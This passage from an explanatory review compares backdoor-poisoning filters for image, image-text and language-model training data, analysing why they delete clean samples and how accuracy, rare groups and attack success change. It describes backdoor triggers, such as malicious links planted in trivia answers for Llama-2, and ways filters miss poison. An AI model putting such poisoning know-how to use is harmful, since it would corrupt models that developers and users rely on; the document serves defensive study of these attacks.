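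SCR may not achieve zero deletions everywhere, for two reasons. It needs 30 images per class that the developer already knows are clean, or 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. All three datasets are also tidy benchmarks with equally large classes, which should help a filter that compares classes with one another. Nobody has yet reported how SCR behaves on a dataset with classes of unequal size or on a mixture like Li and colleagues'.

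Yang and colleagues also tested eight other filters on poisoned datasets, but give no results for them on unpoisoned data. On Tiny ImageNet, one of these filters, AGPD, deleted 0.01% of the clean images under one attack and 36.93% under another. Because the rate varies so much between attacks, no single result under attack can be used to estimate how much clean data the filter would remove when nothing is poisoned.

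The tool in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* flagged about 3% of clean CIFAR-10 in two training runs, its only large false alarms, and nothing in the other three. When 10% of the 50,000 images carried a backdoor, its clustering step flagged no images in any of five runs, although the backdoor worked 97.2% of the time. This is probably because the tool ignores any group that makes up more than 35% of a class, and the 5,000 poisoned images made up half of the target class.

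### Who measured what

Every figure above comes from researchers who were testing a filter of their own. Zhao and colleagues found that GradSentry kept the most clean data on all four of their datasets, and Gao and colleagues found the same for Telltale on theirs. These results may well be right, but the clean-only figures for CUBE, GraCeFul, ASSET and Confusion Training all come from papers that present a newer filter, and the researchers had little reason to look for the settings that would best suit the older ones. GraCeFul's figures come partly from its own creators, since Zhuosheng Zhang and Gongshen Liu worked on both GraCeFul and GradSentry.

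The most extreme figure, GraCeFul's removal of nearly half of WebQA, is a single measurement. None of the other four papers tested GraCeFul or CUBE. Confusion Training is the only one of the nine filters tested in two of the papers, and the second paper tested it only on poisoned data. There, Yang and colleagues found that it removed 0.92% to 5.57% of the clean CIFAR-10 images across 12 attacks. Gao and colleagues' figure of 6.59%, measured without poisoning, is slightly above that range.

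The unflattering results are easier to trust because the researchers had nothing to gain from reporting them. These include Li and colleagues' finding that TraceGuard deletes a fifth of a clean mixture, and the fused tool's false alarms. GradSentry's weak result on WebQA is also consistent with the greater overlap between clean and poisoned samples' scores that the same paper found on that dataset than on the others.

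The evidence for language-model data is particularly thin. It comes from one paper, in which Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, with four datasets of at most 5,000 samples. They also tested it on six other models, but with poisoned data. The best cutoff score was about 0.70 on Qwen2.5 and Mistral and about 0.80 on Vicuna and Pythia, so the retention measured on Llama-2 may not carry over to another model.

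Each of their datasets also contains only one kind of task. Developers often fine-tune a model on a blend of questions, code, conversations and instructions, and a blend made TraceGuard's losses jump. None of the five papers tested a filter on a clean blend of language-model data, so there is no retention figure for that case.

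## Why do filters remove samples from a set with no poison in it?

Much of this loss comes from how the filter chooses its cutoff rather than how it scores samples. Any score ranks the samples, so even in a clean dataset some will rank as the most suspicious. Whether the filter removes them depends on the cutoff, and many rules for choosing it assume that the dataset contains poison.

### Fixed budgets

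The simplest rule is to delete a set number of samples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced one of the best-known filters of this kind. Researchers still use it: *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of source code. For images, it works like this:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset and record its internal representation of each image, a list of numbers from one of the later layers.
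2. Take the images of one class and subtract the class average from each representation.
3. Find the direction in which the class varies most (the top singular vector).
4. Score each image by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
5. Delete the highest-scoring images in the class, 1.5 times as many as the most poisoned images the developer thinks there could be.
6. Do the same for every other class, then retrain.

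If an attacker has put mislabelled images with a trigger into a class, their representations tend to lie apart from the rest, and the direction of greatest variation points towards them. In a clean class, the direction of greatest variation reflects some ordinary difference, perhaps between close-ups and distant shots, but the filter still deletes the images at the extremes.

A developer can calculate the number of deletions in advance. On CIFAR-10, allowing for 250 poisoned images per class means deleting 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 of the 50,000 images. If nothing is poisoned, retention is 92.5%. Allowing for 500 per class lowers it to 85%.

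An attack hardly changes how many clean images the filter removes. Suppose an attacker adds 250 poisoned images to one class and the filter ranks all of them at the top. It deletes those 250, along with 125 clean images from the same class and 3,375 from the nine unpoisoned classes. That is 7.0% of the clean images, compared with 7.5% when there is no attack. For this kind of filter, the clean false-positive rate measured under attack is a good estimate of the share of images it would remove from a clean-only set.

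Other defences with fixed removal budgets also delete samples from a clean dataset. Meta-Sift, as Han and colleagues used it, always deletes 1,000 images, which is 2% of CIFAR-10. BaDLoss deletes 40% of any dataset. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's default for the expected share of poison is 33%, and multiplying that by 1.5 would delete about half of a clean dataset.

Tran and colleagues give a mathematical guarantee, but it only covers data that contains poison. If a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, and the average poisoned representation is at least √(6/ε) standard deviations from the average clean one, then some cutoff removes nearly all the poison and less than a fraction ε of the clean samples. At ε = 5%, the required distance is about 11 standard deviations. As ε approaches zero, this distance grows without limit, so the guarantee doesn't help a developer whose data is clean.

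The filter already computes singular values, which measure how much a class varies along each direction and could help indicate whether it contains poison. For clean birds in CIFAR-10, the largest singular value was 7% above the second largest. After the researchers added backdoored planes labelled as birds, it was 34% above. For cats, the gap went from 14% to 83%. Two classes are too few to set a threshold, but the gap was clearly wider with poison in both. The algorithm doesn't use this gap, so it removes the same number of samples whether or not the class is poisoned.

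### Forced grouping

GraCeFul doesn't ask the developer for an expected poison rate. Instead, it sorts the samples into two groups and deletes the smaller one.

Wu and colleagues start with each sample's gradient, a table of numbers showing how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its error on that sample. They use only the weights of the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. They then apply a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses to separate an image's broad patterns from its fine detail, and keep the 1/64 of the result that describes the broadest patterns. They reduce this to the 32 directions in which the dataset varies most, then use hierarchical clustering to group samples whose reduced gradients point in similar directions until exactly two groups remain. They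 treat the smaller group as poison, assuming that an attacker who wants to stay hidden will poison only a small part of the data.

On a clean set, GraCeFul's rule always deletes at least one sample and can delete up to half. Its worst measured result, the loss of 47.5% of WebQA, is close to that maximum.

An invented example shows why the same filter can be almost perfect under attack. A dataset has 1,000 clean questions, 600 about people and 400 about places, and the gradients of the two groups differ slightly. With no poison, that may be the biggest difference in the dataset, so the filter splits the questions by subject and deletes the 400 about places. If 100 samples with a malicious link are added, and their gradients look very different from all the others, the biggest difference is between those samples and the clean questions. The filter then deletes the 100 poisoned samples and keeps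 all 1,000 clean ones.

Using another clustering method wouldn't solve this. Wu and colleagues tried k-means and spectral clustering in place of hierarchical clustering, and both also reduced attack success to zero on poisoned FreebaseQA. But any method that must return two groups will also split a clean dataset. Gao and colleagues' filter removed 43% to 51% of a clean dataset when they made its last step return two groups.

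A filter could delete a group only if it is well separated from the other, but results from Wu and colleagues suggest that this check wouldn't be safe by itself, because clean data can also form well-separated groups. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and used it to evaluate the clustering, not to decide whether to delete anything. On WebQA with a fixed sentence as the trigger, the groups found by the rival filter CUBE scored 0.67, about as high as many of GraCeFul's, yet around two-thirds of the samples CUBE deleted were clean.

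According to Zhao and colleagues, CUBE trains a small model and takes its hidden states, the numbers inside the model as it processes a sample. It compresses these to fewer dimensions and groups them with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups in advance. HDBSCAN links nearby points into a tree, finds branches that stay dense and contain more than a minimum number of points, and labels everything outside them as noise.

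The minimum group size strongly affects how many clean samples a filter can remove. *FLAME* (2021), a defence for models that many participants train together, sets it to just over half of all the points, so only one group can exist and it must contain more than half of them. With a smaller minimum, clean data can split into several groups plus noise, and a filter that keeps only the largest group can lose more than half of the samples. For example, it would lose 60% of a clean dataset with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%.

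Ordinary text does split into groups like this. *ClusTop* (2023) sorts ordinary documents into topics using HDBSCAN with UMAP, one of the compression methods Zhao and colleagues list for CUBE. CUBE's groups need not be topics, because it uses the hidden states of a model trained on the data being filtered. But when Wu and colleagues plotted those hidden states for poisoned FreebaseQA, the clean samples alone formed two clusters some distance apart. This would explain why CUBE deletes about a third of FreebaseQA's clean samples whether or not there is an attack, since the clean data is already divided and adding poison doesn't change that.

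Zhao and colleagues give similar explanations for both filters' losses, suggesting that clustering may force samples into "abnormal groups" when clean data is diverse. They infer this from the retention figures and did not check what the deleted questions had in common. For GraCeFul, though, the algorithm itself forces the split.

### Cuts read from the distribution of scores

GradSentry scores each sample separately, so a clean question doesn't become suspicious just because it belongs to a small group. It also doesn't have to remove a fixed amount of data, so in principle it could delete nothing.

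Like GraCeFul, it starts with the gradient of the output layer, and to save time it keeps an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns. It then breaks this table down into independent directions of change, each with a singular value that measures its strength, and keeps the 16 largest. The score measures how evenly the change is spread over these directions. If p₁ to p₁₆ are the singular values divided by their sum, the score is

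H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

This is the normalised entropy of the singular values. The next table shows the calculation for four singular values instead of 16, so the divisor is log 4.

| Singular values | Shares of the total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 |
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 80%, 10%, 5%, 5% | 0.51 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.92 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 25% each | 1 |

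With natural logarithms, the terms for the four shares in the second row add up to 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.150 + 0.150 ≈ 0.71. Dividing by log 4 ≈ 1.39 gives 0.51.

Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to score higher because the model has to learn two things from each one. In the malicious-link attack, it has to learn both the trivia answer and the link, which changes the weights in more directions. A clean sample mostly strengthens patterns the model already has.

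The amount of text probably matters as well. Zhao and colleagues show that the output layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token, so with T tokens it has at most T nonzero singular values. The score therefore can't exceed log T / log 16. If training counts only errors in the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, a clean answer of six tokens can't score above 0.65, however unusual it is. The attacker's link adds enough tokens to raise that limit, as would a long clean answer. Long answers won't necessarily score high, but a cutoff that suits trivia may not suit essays or code.

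To choose the cut, GradSentry uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over every sample's score and adds them up into a smooth curve of how common each score is. The width of each bell comes from a standard formula, 1.06 × the standard deviation of the scores × N^(−1/5), where N is the number of samples. For 5,000 samples, this is about a fifth of the standard deviation. Wider bells would smooth away real peaks, and narrower ones would create false peaks.

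If the data is poisoned, the curve should have two peaks, a large one for clean samples and a smaller one further right for poisoned samples. The filter takes the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1, finds the lowest point between them, and deletes every sample with a score above that point.

A clean dataset should have only one peak and therefore no valley, in which case GradSentry falls back on a fixed cut of 0.7. Zhao and colleagues chose this number from their experiments and list datasets with no poison among its intended uses. The filter adapts its cut to the data when there is an attack, but without one, the number of clean samples it deletes can depend entirely on this hand-set constant.

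Zhao and colleagues also worked out which cut gave the highest F1 on each poisoned dataset. With Llama-2-7B and full fine-tuning, it was 0.749 to 0.759 on three of the datasets and 0.813 to 0.822 on WebQA. The fallback of 0.7 is below all of these, so it tends to delete too much. It is furthest off on WebQA, where GradSentry lost the most clean data. This is consistent with the fallback causing much of that loss, but doesn't prove it, because Zhao and colleagues don't report which cut the filter used in the clean-only tests.

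The best cut also depends on the model, and for Vicuna and Pythia it was about 0.80. A sample scores 0.70 if the strongest direction has 54% of the total and the other 15 share the rest equally, and 0.80 if the strongest direction has only 43%. Using the fallback of 0.70 with either model would delete every clean sample that scores between 0.70 and 0.80, while a cut suited to the model would keep most of them. The number of samples in that range depends on the dataset.

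Zhao and colleagues conclude from these differences that a single fixed cutoff for all models is "suboptimal" and that the filter should set the cutoff from the scores. This is sensible for poisoned data, but a clean set may have no valley in its distribution of scores where the filter could place the cutoff.

A fixed cutoff can also remove far too many samples if the scores shift. This may be why the automatic cutoff deleted almost the whole dataset when Zhao and colleagues computed the score from nine of the 28 parts of Llama-2 they tried. A fallback cutoff of 0.7 would do this if almost every sample scored above 0.7 in those parts. The output layer, which GradSentry uses by default, didn't have this problem on the datasets they tested.

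The opposite case, a clean dataset with two peaks, could be worse. Suppose 70% of a dataset consists of short trivia answers with low scores and 30% of long explanations with high scores. GradSentry would place its cut in the valley between the two peaks and delete roughly the 30% that are long explanations. The shape of the curve doesn't show whether the right-hand peak is an attack or a different kind of question.

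### Agreement between rankings

TraceGuard, Li and colleagues' filter for captioned images, is meant to be more careful. It looks for agreement between rankings and works out for itself how much to delete:

1. Measure six things about each pair and combine them into five rankings.
2. Count how many of the five rankings place the pair in their top 10%. This gives each pair an agreement count from 0 to 5.
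3. Choose one ranking as the base, and consider deleting its top 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, and so on up to 70%.
4. For each of these fractions, calculate the contrast, which is the average agreement count inside the group minus the average outside it. A fraction qualifies if its contrast is at least 1.
5. Among the qualifying fractions, choose the one with the highest value of fraction × (contrast − 2). If none qualifies, choose 1%.
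6. Check whether a different group fits better, such as all the pairs that share an uncommon phrase, and delete the final group.

The fractions do not include zero, so the filter selects 1% of the pairs, or 1,000 out of 100,000, even if step 4 finds no sign of poison. Step 6 can replace this group with another, but it always deletes some pairs.

Li and colleagues measured losses of 5% to 20% on clean data, well above that minimum. The way the contrast works may explain this. A tenth of all pairs are in the top 10% of any ranking, with or without poison. If the five rankings were unrelated, as if someone had shuffled the dataset five times, each pair in the top 10% of the base ranking would get 1 point from that ranking and an average of 0.1 from each of the other four, for an average total of 1.4. Pairs outside the top 10% would average 0.4. The contrast would be 1.0, exactly the minimum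 for qualifying. No other fraction would reach 1.0 on average, so before step 6 the filter would select either 10% or 1% of completely random data, depending on chance.

Real rankings overlap, which increases the contrast further. One of the six measurements is how much better a caption matches the captions of similar images after one phrase is removed, and three of the five rankings use it. A harmless caption with one odd phrase can therefore end up near the top of those three rankings because of that phrase alone, and the filter will count this as agreement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings share features and that the count is not a probability of poisoning.

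Ranking also makes whether a pair is removed depend on the rest of the dataset. The filter removes the top 10% of the whole mixture, not of each source, so a source with more unusual captions loses more than its share. This plausibly explains why the filter removed a much larger share of CC3M's pairs in the mixture than when CC3M was filtered alone.

The same problem appears when there is only a little poison. Li and colleagues tested BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack on models that match images with captions, at four poison rates above zero but below 5%. Each time, TraceGuard deleted 10% of the dataset but none of the poisoned samples. It is supposed to adjust how much it deletes to the amount of poison, yet at Li and colleagues' standard poison rate for this attack, it deleted only 5% of the dataset and caught all the poison.

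### Can any filter tell a backdoor from ordinary data?

A developer could allow any of these filters to delete nothing, but the filter would then need a way to recognise clean data, and there may be a limit to how well anything can do that. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

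Their main example uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted hats onto some pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the altered dataset became more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, but a photograph of a cat in a hat could also be genuine and correctly labelled.

Models can learn from clean data to associate an object with a label, so an attacker sometimes doesn't need to touch the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". They cite earlier work in which deer antlers did the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

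Imagine two identical datasets, each with a few hundred pictures of cats in hats. In the first, an attacker added the hats to create a backdoor. In the second, the pictures came from people who dress up their cats. A filter that has only the files must treat both datasets the same way, so it either deletes clean data from the second or leaves the backdoor in the first. Improving the score or the cutoff can't prevent both errors.

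Every filter therefore has to assume something. Khaddaj and colleagues sort the assumptions behind existing defences into four kinds, and explain how each can fail:

- Poisoned samples lie apart from clean ones inside the model. Spectral Signatures relies on this. An attacker who knows about the defence can design samples that don't.
- The trigger has a certain form, such as being small. A hat doesn't fit.
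- Poisoned samples don't help the model to get clean samples right. Some clean-label attacks get around this.
- The features that a model needs appear in more samples than an attacker could poison. In real data, many useful features are rare.

A filter can miss poison in all of these ways. The first can also lead it to remove clean data, because a small group of unusual but harmless samples may lie apart from the rest too.

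Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on samples with that feature changes when one more such sample is added to the training set. They argue that the assumption is fair because a backdoor has to be strong to work, and a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's own.

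A clean dataset also has a strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that one extra picture of a rare dog breed can quickly improve the model's accuracy on that breed, while one more picture of grass makes little difference. On clean data, their filter could delete these rare and useful pictures. The filter also deletes a fixed number of images. In most of their tests this was the highest-scoring 10%, which would be 5,000 images on clean CIFAR-10.

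Khaddaj and colleagues support this argument with examples from image classification, not a formal proof covering every kind of data. Their pasted hats are only somewhat realistic, although they point out that better editing could fix that. The argument also rules out only filters that assume nothing, and developers often know a good deal about what normal data looks like. Cats in hats appear in ordinary photographs, but one in ten trivia answers wouldn't normally end with an invitation to click on the same link. Information from outside the dataset, such as who supplied each sample, can also separate cases that look identical in the files.

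The argument also doesn't explain most of the losses in this section. Even if poisoned images were easy to identify, Spectral Signatures would delete 3,750 images from clean CIFAR-10, because the number it removes doesn't depend on what it finds. GraCeFul would also still have to split WebQA into two groups.

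## What is lost when clean samples are removed?

The harm from deleting clean samples depends on which ones are deleted. Removing near-copies of other samples may not make a model any worse, but if a defence removes the only pictures of an unusual bird, the model may never learn to recognise that bird.

### Accuracy after filtering

The most direct way to measure what is lost is to filter a clean dataset, train a model on what remains, and compare it with a model trained on the full dataset. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* reports this test for CIFAR-10. The model classified 94.45% of test images correctly without filtering, and 91.71% or 91.74% with it, depending on which of two scores the filter used. Filtering raised the error rate by roughly half, from 5.55% to about 8.3%.

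This filter first trains a network to place similar images close together, without using their labels. In one version, it then rejects any image whose label differs from the most common label among its 2,500 nearest neighbours. It restores some rejected images with a new label if the neighbours agree strongly enough. Wrong new labels could have caused part of the drop. To see what each step does, the researchers added 1,000 poisoned images to CIFAR-10 and ran the steps separately.

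| Steps used | Clean images kept | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 94.19% |
| Relabelling only | 100% | 94.06% |
| Deletion only | 88.95% | 91.94% |
| Deletion and relabelling | 88.95% | 92.37% |

Deletion alone cost 2.25 points and relabelling alone cost 0.13, so deletion probably caused most of the loss on the clean set too.

The loss is also too large to come from having fewer images. Even if the error rate were inversely proportional to the size of the training set, which would be an unusually strong effect, deleting 11% of the images at random would raise it only from 5.81% to about 6.5%. The filter raised it to 8.06%, so the images it deleted were probably more useful than average. This is consistent with how the filter works, because it deletes images whose labels disagree with their neighbours'. Such an image may be a cat that looks like a dog, which a model needs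 in order to learn to tell cats from dogs.

For language models, Zhao and colleagues report post-filtering accuracy only for their poisoned question-answering sets. We can still estimate how deleting clean samples affects accuracy by comparing two of their filters, CUBE and GradSentry. Both deleted all or nearly all of the poison, but CUBE deleted far more clean samples. Accuracy was lower after CUBE than after GradSentry in 14 of the 16 tests, and 1.8 points lower on average across all 16. The NQ dataset is the most informative because the amount of clean data CUBE deleted there varied so much.

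| Trigger in NQ | Clean samples CUBE deleted | Accuracy after CUBE | Accuracy after GradSentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 9.2% | 74.55% | 75.00% |
| Fixed sentence | 9.1% | 74.55% | 74.40% |
| Several words | 34.6% | 72.80% | 75.20% |
| Bible style | 41.7% | 72.10% | 74.45% |

Losing a tenth of the clean questions made no clear difference, while losing more than a third lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points. This relationship is not consistent across datasets. CUBE deleted about a fifth of the clean questions in WebQA and over a third in FreebaseQA, but the average gap in accuracy was larger on WebQA (2.6 points against 1.4).

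Individual results in these tests are noisy. When the trigger in FreebaseQA was a fixed sentence, GraCeFul deleted exactly the poisoned samples, and GradSentry deleted the same samples plus one clean one. The remaining training sets differed by only that sample, yet the models trained on them scored 54.55% and 62.40%. A gap of a few points in a single test may have nothing to do with the filter, so the pattern across all 16 tests is better evidence of its effect.

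### When deletion costs almost nothing

Deleting as many samples as the filter did, but at random, tests whether a dataset can lose that many without reducing clean accuracy. Li and colleagues ran this control, called matched-size random removal, for several attacks on models that match images with text. For one attack, a text-guided backdoor, the TraceGuard filter deleted 10% of the image-text pairs. Deleting the same number at random gave an average clean test accuracy of 39.8% over three training runs, compared with 39.5% when nothing was deleted. For the BadCLIP attack, the figures were 58.2% and 58.0%.

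Deleting clean samples can even help if they are of poor quality. Li and colleagues also tested VDC, a filter that uses a pretrained model to look for text that doesn't match its image. In five of their attacks, it deleted 31% of the clean pairs. Compared with no filtering, performance on ordinary inputs changed by +3.8, +2.7, +0.2, −7.8 and −9.4 points. The gains could come from removing wrong captions, which are common in web data. The changes also include the effect of deleting poison, so they don't isolate the effect of deleting clean pairs. But they show that two filtered sets with the same clean-sample retention can produce very different models.

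Liu and colleagues' defence refused an average of 3.39% of clean test inputs, but the share of clean inputs that the model answered correctly fell only from 92.44% to 91.71%. The model would therefore have got only about a fifth of the refused inputs right. Removing such difficult samples from training could still reduce accuracy, because a model may need them to get similar inputs right later.

### Rare samples and minority groups

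Vitaly Feldman gave a general argument in 2020 for why rare training samples matter. Many datasets contain a few common kinds of sample and a long tail of rare kinds. Each rare kind may have only one or two examples, but together the rare kinds can make up a large part of the data a model handles in use. To handle them correctly, the model has to memorise those few examples. Ignoring a lone sample is risky because it may be either an error or the only example of something real.

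Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 clean bird photographs, of which 8,000 show 20 common species and 2,000 show 1,000 rare species, with two photographs per rare species. If a filter deletes the most isolated 20% of the images and these are the rare birds, retention is 80%, but no photographs of the 1,000 rare species remain for training. Deleting 20% at random would also give 80% retention, but it would remove both photographs of only about 40 rare species (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000).

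Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found that a real filter can behave like the first one. They tested EPIC, the filter that drops isolated images, on two datasets. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds, and its rarest group is water birds on land. The other dataset was a tenth of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that the model had to sort into blond and not blond, and its rarest group was blond men. In general, EPIC deleted the rarest group at about the same rate as the poison.

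To measure the damage, they compared ordinary EPIC with a version that could not delete images from under-represented groups. The table gives the model's overall accuracy and its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it handles worst. All figures are averages of three runs.

| Dataset and attack | Worst group, rare images protected | Worst group, ordinary EPIC | Overall, rare images protected | Overall, ordinary EPIC |
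|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% | 55.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, attack on one group | 59.1% | 55.3% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, targeted attack | 50.2% | 43.5% | 95.8% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% | 40.5% | 93.9% | 94.0% |

The three differences on Waterbirds are either smaller than the variation between runs or not much larger. The CelebA result is much clearer. Worst-group accuracy was 14.3 points lower with ordinary EPIC, while overall accuracy was practically unchanged, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. Deleting the rare images also brought no real gain in security, since attack success differed by no more than half a point.

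Giving rare samples extra weight in training is one remedy, but the usual methods for finding them also find poison. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first model, collects the samples it gets wrong, and repeats them many times when training a second model. On the full CelebA set with a backdoor, it picked out 96.7% of the blond men and 99.9% of the poisoned images. The backdoor then worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers removed the poison from the repeated samples. Adding a filter didn't solve the problem, because a filter strict enough to stop the attack deleted too many rare samples, and a more lenient one left poison that the extra weighting then amplified.

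In theory, some filters could do better. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove a result about poison that an attacker makes by flipping the labels of samples from the group that the model finds easiest. Let μ_c be the average probability that the model gives to the correct label in some clean group, μ_p the average it gives to the false label on the poison, and σ the standard deviation of both probabilities. If

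σ ≤ ½(μ_c − μ_p) × √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1),

then a random clean sample from the group has a lower training error than a random poisoned sample with a probability above 1 − ε. For a probability of 90%, σ can be at most about 12% of the gap between the two averages. The researchers present this as bad news for methods that give extra weight to samples with high error, since these would favour the poison. For a filter that deletes such samples, it's good news, because the poison would rank above even a rare clean group. But the result covers only this kind of wrong-label poison, and it assumes that the probabilities vary very little.

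Filters that compare samples with a small set of known clean ones may also delete minority samples, as EPIC does. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect this because the clean set is unlikely to contain enough minority samples. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that BaDLoss, one such filter, may flag more images from small classes, since the model's record on an image is less stable when it has few similar images to learn from. They don't measure how large the effect is.

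Deletions can also harm the people who supplied the data. Li and colleagues caution that a deletion does not prove that a contributor meant harm. On a clean dataset, every contributor whose samples the filter deletes is innocent. If a company banned contributors because the filter deleted their samples, the bans could fall mostly on one group, because a filter's mistakes tend to cluster in particular sources.

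### Can deleting clean samples help the attacker?

If a filter misses some of the poison, deleting clean samples makes the remaining poison a larger part of the training set. With a poison rate r, a poison recall R and a clean false-positive rate f, the poison rate after filtering is

r(1 − R) / [r(1 − R) + (1 − r)(1 − f)].

When poison is rare, this is close to r(1 − R)/(1 − f). Deleting 5% of the clean samples therefore raises the surviving poison's share of the remaining data by about 5%, and deleting half doubles it.

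Li and colleagues looked for this effect by training models on the same poisoned data after deleting different sets of samples. The table shows attack success for three attacks, and each number comes from one training run. For the second row, they deleted as many randomly chosen clean samples as TraceGuard deleted in total.

| Samples deleted | ToxicTextCLIP | Shadowcast | MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
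| None | 81.16% | 97.17% | 94.33% |
| Random clean samples | 94.42% | 98.17% | 76.00% |
| Only the poison that TraceGuard found | 78.98% | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Everything TraceGuard flagged | 91.72% | 0.17% | 0.83% |

On ToxicTextCLIP, deleting only the detected poison gave an attack success rate of 78.98%. When the clean samples that TraceGuard had wrongly flagged were also deleted, the rate was 91.72%. Taken at face value, deleting those clean samples raised the attack success rate by almost 13 percentage points.

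This result probably doesn't show that deleting clean samples strengthens the attack. TraceGuard deleted only about 4% of the clean samples, so surviving poison's share of the data rose by about 4%, which seems too small a change to have such a large effect. The results also vary from run to run. Without any filtering, ToxicTextCLIP succeeded 81.16% of the time here but 93.1% of the time in Li and colleagues' main experiment, a gap nearly as large as the supposed effect. On MP-Nav, attack success fell by 18 points after random clean samples were deleted.

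In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) attacked a model fine-tuned on 500 CIFAR-10 images, 50 from each class. They slightly altered a few pictures of ships so that the model would mistake one particular frog for a ship. As a defence, they deleted the images in each class that were furthest from the class average in the model's internal representation. With 25 altered ships, deleting 40% of the training set only reduced attack success from 75% to 70%. They attribute this to poison playing a larger part in training as clean samples are removed.

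Attack success still fell, and there may be another reason it fell so little. The 25 altered images made up half of the ship class, so they would have pulled the class average towards themselves. The filter may then have deleted unaltered ship images and left many of the altered ones in place. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that an attacker can shift the average in this way.

Their other figures allow a rough check. In one experiment they used ten altered ships and deleted more and more of the training set. In another, they used fewer altered ships and no filter. The next table compares models trained on the same number of poisoned images.

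| Poisoned images left | Clean images deleted | Attack success after filtering | Attack success with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 27 | 49.50% | 49.50% |
| 5 | 45 | 37.50% | 42.50% |
| 3 | 63 | 22.25% | 28.00% |

Attack success was the same or lower after filtering, which suggests that deleting clean images did not make the remaining poison much more powerful. The comparison is imperfect because the attacker designed the ten images to work together, and the survivors may be less effective than a set designed to be that small. The filter also deleted at most 13% of the clean images in these cases, so deleting half of them could still matter. Neither paper provides good evidence that losses of a few per cent help an attacker.

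### Accuracy lost by deleting poison

A model can also become less accurate because the filter correctly deleted the poison. When Li and colleagues used TraceGuard against Shadowcast and MP-Nav, which both poison the fine-tuning data of models that answer questions about images, clean test accuracy fell by 18 and 14 points respectively. The filter also deleted some clean samples (7.39% of the total for Shadowcast and 4.45% for MP-Nav), but accuracy figures from the same set of training runs suggest that removing the poison caused the drop.

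| Samples deleted | Shadowcast | MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.17% | 88.33% |
| Random clean samples | 93.00% | 82.33% |
| Only the poison that TraceGuard found | 69.67% | 69.67% |
| Everything TraceGuard flagged | 72.00% | 74.50% |

Accuracy fell by about 20 points when only the poisoned samples were removed. It was slightly higher when the flagged clean samples were removed too. TraceGuard had found all of the poison in both attacks, so a further control that deleted all known poison amounted to training on the same data again. This control gave accuracies of 69.50% and 70.17%, which suggests that the large drop was not due to chance.

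Li and colleagues conclude that removing poison can itself change what a model learns about ordinary inputs, but they don't explain how. One possible explanation is that poisoned samples with plausible images and text also work as normal training data, so removing them takes away some useful examples.

Removing poison can also raise clean test accuracy. With the text-guided backdoor, deleting all of the poison raised the average from 39.5% to 51.6%. TraceGuard reached 50.3% while also deleting about 5% of the clean pairs, so any harm from those deletions was small compared with the gain.

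Filtering a poisoned dataset can remove both poisoned and clean samples, so the difference in accuracy between models trained on the filtered and unfiltered data combines the effects of both losses. Separating these effects requires a control model trained with only the poisoned samples removed, which a developer can't produce without knowing which samples are poisoned. If the dataset contains only clean samples, every removal is a mistake, so any change in accuracy comes from those mistakes, apart from random variation in training.

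## How does keeping clean samples trade off against removing poisoned ones?

A filter that deletes more samples usually removes more poisoned samples but also more clean ones. The number of clean samples lost for each extra poisoned one removed depends on how well the filter's score separates the two, where the deletion threshold is already set, and how much of the dataset is poisoned.

### Moving the cut

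Once a filter has scored every sample, each possible deletion threshold gives a poison recall and a clean false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold only adds samples to the deleted set, so neither rate can fall. Plotting these pairs gives the filter's trade-off curve, called the ROC curve, which runs from deleting nothing to deleting everything. Random deletion gives a straight line between those two ends. A good score gives a curve that climbs steeply at first, because nearly all of the most suspicious samples are poisoned.

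Zhao and colleagues measured some points on such curves by computing GradSentry's score from different parts of Llama-2-7B. Their set had 5,000 trivia questions, 500 of them poisoned. They report recall and F1 at the filter's automatic cut and at the cut that maximises F1. The clean deletions in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Part of the model | Cut | Poison caught (of 500) | Clean deleted (of 4,500) |
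|---|---|---|---|
| A middle layer | Automatic | 500 | practically all |
| A middle layer | Best F1 | 474 | 20 |
| Last attention layer | Automatic | 489 | 70 |
| Last attention layer | Best F1 | 465 | 33 |
| Output layer | Automatic | 500 | 2 |
| Output layer | Best F1 | 500 | 1 |

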